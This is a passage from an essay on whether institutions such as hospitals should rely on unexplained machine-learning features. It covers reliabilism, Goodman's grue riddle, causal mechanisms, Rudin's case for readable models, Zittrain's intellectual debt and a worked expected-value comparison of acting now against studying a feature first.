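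A hospital can deal with the first problem by freezing the model. The factory's problem is harder, because conditions there changed while the model stayed the same. But drugs can have this problem too. Doctors used penicillin for years without knowing how it killed bacteria, and by 1948 more than half of the staphylococcus samples at one London hospital were resistant to it. Laboratories discovered the resistance by testing samples, which didn't require knowing how the drug worked.

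Long use of a drug can show that it works without showing that it is safe for everyone. A person with a headache finds out within hours whether aspirin has helped, and millions of people have tried it. Yet aspirin had been in use for eighty years before doctors linked it, around 1980, to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness that can strike children given aspirin for flu.

The analogy is also limited in a more basic way, because people learned about aspirin by taking it and seeing what happened. That is more like a trial of the nurse's phone calls than a test of how well cluster C predicts returns. Aspirin and lithium don't justify skipping the trial, though they are good arguments for using an unexplained treatment that has passed one.

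### Trusting the process

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, offer a more general defence, which they call *computational reliabilism*. A doctor is justified in believing a program's result if the program is reliable, meaning that it produces trustworthy results most of the time. If a program calculates chemotherapy doses, the doctor doesn't have to follow the calculation but does need evidence that the program is reliable. Durán and Jongsma list four kinds:

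- checks against known solutions and experimental data;
- tests of whether a result depends on some quirk of the model;
- a history of successes and failures with similar methods;
- the judgement of experts.

They also doubt that explanation software can do the job instead. If a second program is used to explain the first one's answer, the doctor has to trust the second program, which may be just as hard to check. This objection doesn't apply to a model that people can read directly. The view also has supporters outside medicine. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) discusses it in astronomy, where researchers use complex software to turn telescope data into pictures.

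In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) writes that reliability is "not merely a matter of track record", so even reliabilism does not treat a good track record alone as enough. A reliable program must be one that would usually be right across the range of cases it might be given, including those it hasn't been given yet.

His example is a network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to recognise criminals from photographs of their faces. They used about 1,850 pictures, roughly 1,120 of them showing people with no convictions, and reported an AUC of 0.95. To check for overfitting, they shuffled the labels and trained the network again. Its accuracy fell to 48%, about the same as guessing, so overfitting did not explain the original result.

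Durán argues that nobody should believe the network anyway. Whether someone is a criminal depends on laws, courts and social circumstances, and the network had no connection with anything researchers know about these. Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West, who teach a course on misleading uses of data, found a simpler problem: the pictures of criminals came from the police and the others came from the internet, and the people in the internet pictures were more likely to be smiling slightly. Shuffling the labels couldn't have revealed this, because it destroys real patterns and artefacts alike.

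Durán's version of reliabilism is therefore less favourable to unnamed features than it first appears. He groups the evidence into technical performance, links with scientific knowledge, and acceptance by the people who scrutinise the results. Cluster C could do well on performance and acceptance, but a feature that matches no concept is difficult to link with existing knowledge. Its inputs may still provide a partial link. Pathologists can't name the 128 numbers in the prostate test, but they know that a tumour's tissue structure is related to how the tumour behaves. Durán treats no single kind of evidence as decisive, so a weak link doesn't necessarily rule a feature out.

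He also warns that a program may be reliable only locally. When hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, only a fraction of its results came close to the local doctors' judgement.

Reliabilism is least helpful when a doctor and a program disagree. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) argues that it can settle the disagreement only if one of them is demonstrably more reliable, and that such cases are rare and hard to establish. Overall accuracy may not show which is more reliable for a particular patient. A program that is right for 90% of patients may do worse than a doctor who is right for 80% if the patient belongs to a group the program handles badly.

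In 2020, the philosopher Maya Krishnan questioned the demand for interpretability on different grounds. She argued that the word has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as avoiding discrimination. They could often pursue that goal directly, for example by comparing a model's errors between groups. But a direct test finds only the problems that somebody thought to test for. Researchers found the misleading chest-pain pattern in the pneumonia data only when they could read the model.

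### Why expect the pattern to continue?

A track record consists of past cases, and the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that past cases always support more than one prediction. He illustrated this with an invented word, "grue". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* defines it, a thing is grue if it is green and examined before a certain time, or blue and not examined before then.

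If the cutoff in the definition of "grue" is the start of 2030, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. An emerald dug up in 2031 will be green if all emeralds are green, but blue if all emeralds are grue. The evidence fits both hypotheses equally well.

Whether a word's definition mentions a date depends on the language used to define it. Suppose some people grow up with the words "grue" and "bleen", where "bleen" means blue if examined before 2030 and green otherwise. To explain "green" to them, we would have to say "grue if examined before 2030, and bleen otherwise". So we can't dismiss "grue" as artificial just because our definition of it mentions a date.

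The invented hospital has a less fanciful version of this problem. Suppose it will switch to new records software in January. One hypothesis is that 18% of patients in cluster C return. Another is that 18% return if they leave before January, and 6% if they leave afterwards. All of last year's records fit both. The first is probably right if the cluster reflects an illness, but the second might be if the cluster comes from the way the old software stored diagnosis codes. Holding back a random fifth of last year's records for testing can't show which is right, because those patients left before January too. Testing the cluster in February would settle this question, but the same question could arise about the next change.

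Goodman answered that people prefer "green" because they have used it in so many past predictions. He called this *entrenchment*. By that standard, an unnamed feature always starts at a disadvantage, since nobody has used it before. But every useful scientific concept was once new, and entrenchment describes our habits without showing that they are good.

Another answer, from machine learning, is to choose the simplest hypothesis that fits. *Methodological Blind Spots in Machine Learning Fairness* (2019) explains that this principle underlies the mathematical theory of learning but can fail when the data contain nonsensical trends. Measured by length, "all emeralds are grue" is also as simple as "all emeralds are green". *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) argues that people who define their concepts "against the grain of the world" should expect to make bad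 predictions. That seems right, but an analyst looking at 64 unnamed numbers has no easy way to tell which concepts those are.

Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, tries to repair the appeal to simplicity. Anyone can make a theory look short by inventing a symbol that stands for all of it, but people may not be able to directly measure what the symbol stands for with an ordinary margin of error. Scorzato would therefore judge a theory's complexity only in terms of quantities that people can plausibly measure. On this account, being short doesn't make "patients in C return more often" simple, because working out who is in C requires an entire network. Scorzato acknowledges that no solution to the riddle is widely accepted.

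Buckner uses the riddle to argue in favour of unnamed features. The philosopher W. V. Quine suggested that people evolved to notice properties such as green because noticing them helped our ancestors survive. Buckner argues that in areas our ancestors never had to deal with, such as predicting how a protein folds, the features that seem natural to people may not be the most useful, and a network may do better with others. He suggests testing these features by intervening on them. If scientists can use a pattern to make a protein fold in a chosen way, the pattern is probably more than an artefact.

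The riddle applies to named features too, because the data alone don't favour "green" either. People choose between hypotheses using what else they know. For example, they know that gemstones don't change colour at New Year. An analyst with an unnamed feature has less of this knowledge, so they have more reason to find out how the data were produced and to keep testing.

### Does a causal claim need a mechanism?

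In 2007, the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued that doctors normally need two kinds of evidence to establish that one thing causes another. They need evidence that the cause makes a difference to the outcome, such as a correlation or a trial result, and evidence of a mechanism that connects the two.

A deliberately absurd trial shows the appeal of this idea. In 2000, the doctor Leonard Leibovici took the records of 3,393 patients who had been in hospital with bloodstream infections four to ten years earlier. He divided the patients at random into two groups, and someone said a prayer for one group. The patients in that group had had shorter fevers and hospital stays, and both differences were statistically significant. Hardly anyone concluded that prayer can change the past, because there is no plausible way for it to do so.

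The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial is a warning against relying on mechanisms. Patients who have extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppress extra heartbeats. Doctors therefore had a clear mechanism and prescribed the drugs widely. When researchers later tested them against placebo, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

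Defenders of the Russo–Williamson thesis can accept this result, because they ask for evidence of a mechanism in addition to a trial. Evidence that some mechanism exists can be enough, even if doctors don't know every step, and a well-run trial can provide part of that evidence by ruling out other explanations. Aspirin could meet this standard before 1971, since a chemical that people swallow can plausibly affect their pain.

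Not knowing the mechanism is very different from having good reason to think there isn't one. There is good reason to think that no mechanism links the prayer, the ticker symbols or the ovarian reading at 2.79 to the outcome. For accounting ratios or tumour tissue, a mechanism is plausible even if nobody can describe it.

The thesis also concerns only causal claims. A hospital can forecast that patients in C will return without evidence of a mechanism, but on this view it needs some to establish that phoning them will help. A nurse might provide that evidence by recording how often a call uncovers a mixed-up prescription.

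### Could a readable model do as well?

Cynthia Rudin, whose team entered a readable model in the FICO credit contest, thinks people often give up on explanation too early. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that institutions should use models people can read rather than opaque ones with explanations added afterwards.

One of her examples is COMPAS, a proprietary program that some American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its questionnaire has more than 100 items. Rudin and her colleagues found a short rule that was about as accurate. It predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three.

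She also has a general reason to expect such results. When many models predict about equally well, there is a good chance at least one of them is simple. A readable model can even end up more accurate, because analysts who understand its mistakes can correct the data and try again. Rudin would allow an opaque model for a serious decision only after people had tried and failed to build a readable one as good.

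Durán and Jongsma answer that restricting medicine to readable models could defeat the purpose of using AI. Hatherley and colleagues note that Rudin's case is strongest when the data come in columns that already mean something, such as age and previous offences. The pixels of a tissue slide have no such meaning, although Rudin cites image models made more readable with little loss of accuracy. The prostate test has not clearly met her standard, because its developers compared it with three crude risk groups rather than with the best readable score they could build from the same clinical measurements.

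Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, suggests that opacity is a problem in medicine to the extent that it stops a model from working on new patients or stops doctors from using it well. Whether a model needs to be readable would then depend on the case. A program that sorts slides for a pathologist to check anyway might not need to be.

### Intellectual debt

In 2019, the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain raised a different worry, about what happens when *intellectual debt* accumulates. He uses the term for relying on answers that work before knowing why they work. A little of this debt can be sensible, and someone may find the explanation later, as Vane did for aspirin.

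If doctors don't know how two drugs work, they may have to give them together to find out whether the combination is dangerous. Ten such drugs make 45 pairs, and 100 make 4,950. Predictive systems that affect each other pose the same problem. In the invented hospital, the nurse's phone calls change which patients return, so they also change the data for any other model that uses returns. If nobody can say what cluster C represents, it is hard to foresee which models the calls will disrupt.

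Zittrain also describes an incident from 2011, when two booksellers on Amazon offered *The Making of a Fly*, a biology textbook, for millions of dollars. Each seller's software set its price automatically. One charged 0.9983 times the other's price, and the other charged 1.270589 times the first one's. Each full round therefore multiplied the prices by

0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.268.

At that rate, a $50 book costs about $24 million after 55 rounds. The actual price peaked at more than $23 million before someone noticed.

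Both pricing rules were readable, so understanding each system separately isn't enough to prevent such accidents. Somebody has to look at the systems together. In this case, a price cap would also have worked, without anyone needing to understand the rival's software.

*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* discusses *update opacity*, where users can't tell how or why a new version of a model behaves differently from the old one. A doctor who has learned over the years when to trust a program may have to relearn this after an update. An institution can limit the problem by updating rarely and by running the old and new versions side by side on the same cases.

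### Acting now or waiting

Whether to act before an explanation arrives also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose a hospital finds a feature that seems to identify patients who can safely go home a day early. The hospital puts the probability that the feature is genuine at 0.8. If it is genuine, acting on it brings a gain of 10 units a month, on whatever scale the hospital uses to weigh free beds against harm to patients. If it isn't, some patients go home too soon, and acting on it brings a loss of 30 units a month.

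If the hospital starts at once and never checks, its average gain per month is

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2,

which adds up to 2T over T months.

Alternatively, it can study the feature for six months, during which it gains nothing, and then act only if the feature is genuine. Assuming that the study always gets the right answer, the average gain is

0.8 × 10 × (T − 6) = 8T − 48.

This is more than 2T when T is greater than eight. If the hospital expects to use the feature for only a few months, because it is about to replace its records system, the study isn't worth the delay. If it expects to use the feature for years, the hospital should do the study first.

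But the hospital might also learn by acting. Suppose that a false feature would give itself away after one month, because patients who went home too soon would come back. The hospital would then stop, having lost 30 once. Starting at once now gives

0.8 × 10 × T − 0.2 × 30 = 8T − 6,

which beats the study by 42, however long the hospital goes on using the feature.

| Months of use planned | Act and never check | Study for six months first | Act, and stop after a month if false |
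|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 42 |
| 8 | 16 | 16 | 58 |
| 12 | 24 | 48 | 90 |
| 24 | 48 | 144 | 186 |

Whether to act at once depends mostly on how quickly people can detect mistakes. If a false feature takes d months to detect, acting at once yields 8T − 6d, which beats the study only when d is less than eight. A fund that makes 1,000 trades a day may discover a false feature within weeks. Eight months is too short to find the mistakes of a test that predicts whether a cancer will spread within ten years, and doctors might never discover the mistake behind the hopeless cluster in intensive care.

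The *size of the loss* can reverse the answer even when feedback is fast. If a false feature cost 300 a month instead of 30, acting for one month before stopping would yield 8T − 60, which is worse than the study. The hospital could get around this by starting with a tenth of its patients. If one month of that were enough to expose a false feature, the average gain would be

0.8 × (1 + 10 × (T − 1)) − 0.2 × 30 = 8T − 13.2,

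which is better than either alternative. A tenth of the patients also provides less evidence, though, so the trial might have to run for longer.

*Reversibility* matters because stopping doesn't undo every loss. Suppose a false feature causes the original loss of 30 in its first month and also does permanent harm that the hospital values at 250. Acting at once then yields 8T − 6 − 0.2 × 250 = 8T − 56, and waiting is better again.

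### What the sum leaves out

The calculation adds together different people's gains and losses. The hospital gets the free beds, while a patient sent home too soon suffers the harm. A hospital that counted only its own losses might put the loss from a false feature at 5 a month instead of 30, and would then see little reason to study it. Since 2012, Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, has cut payments to hospitals with unusually many readmissions, which shifts some of the loss back to the hospital. But waiting also harms patients, because the 48 that the hospital gives up during a six-month study includes beds that other patients needed.

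The sum also leaves out whether anyone agreed to take the risk. People can consent to a treatment without knowing its mechanism. They can reasonably agree to take lithium, for example, if they know how well it works and what the side effects are. But they need to know they have a choice, and a patient sent home early because of an unnamed feature may never learn that there was one. Most patients also couldn't evaluate the evidence themselves. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) argues that ordinary people can't be expected to check a model's reliability, so the developers and the institutions that use it have to demonstrate it.

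Even when a prediction is reliable, deciding what to do can depend on values. Durán and Jongsma describe a program that warns that a premature baby may develop sepsis. To be safe, some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become ill. If the program simply recommends antibiotics, it makes that choice for the parents. Véliz and colleagues worry that an opaque program could conceal value judgements, such as how much pain is worth enduring for a longer life.

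Finally, the probability of 0.8 may be little more than a guess. A fund can look at how thousands of similar signals performed later, and about half the return from mined stock predictors survived. A hospital seldom has many similar features to count, so its estimate may come from the people who discovered this one and hope it is genuine. Small errors matter if the hospital never checks. Acting throughout breaks even at a probability of 0.75, so if the true probability is 0.7, the hospital loses 2 a month instead of gaining 2.

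Fast feedback makes the guess much less important. If a false feature gives itself away after a month, starting at once beats a six-month study whenever

30 × (1 − p) < 10 × p × 6,

where p is the probability that the feature is genuine. That holds for any p above one third, so a hospital that could be sure of catching its mistake within a month wouldn't need to know whether the true figure was 0.5 or 0.8.
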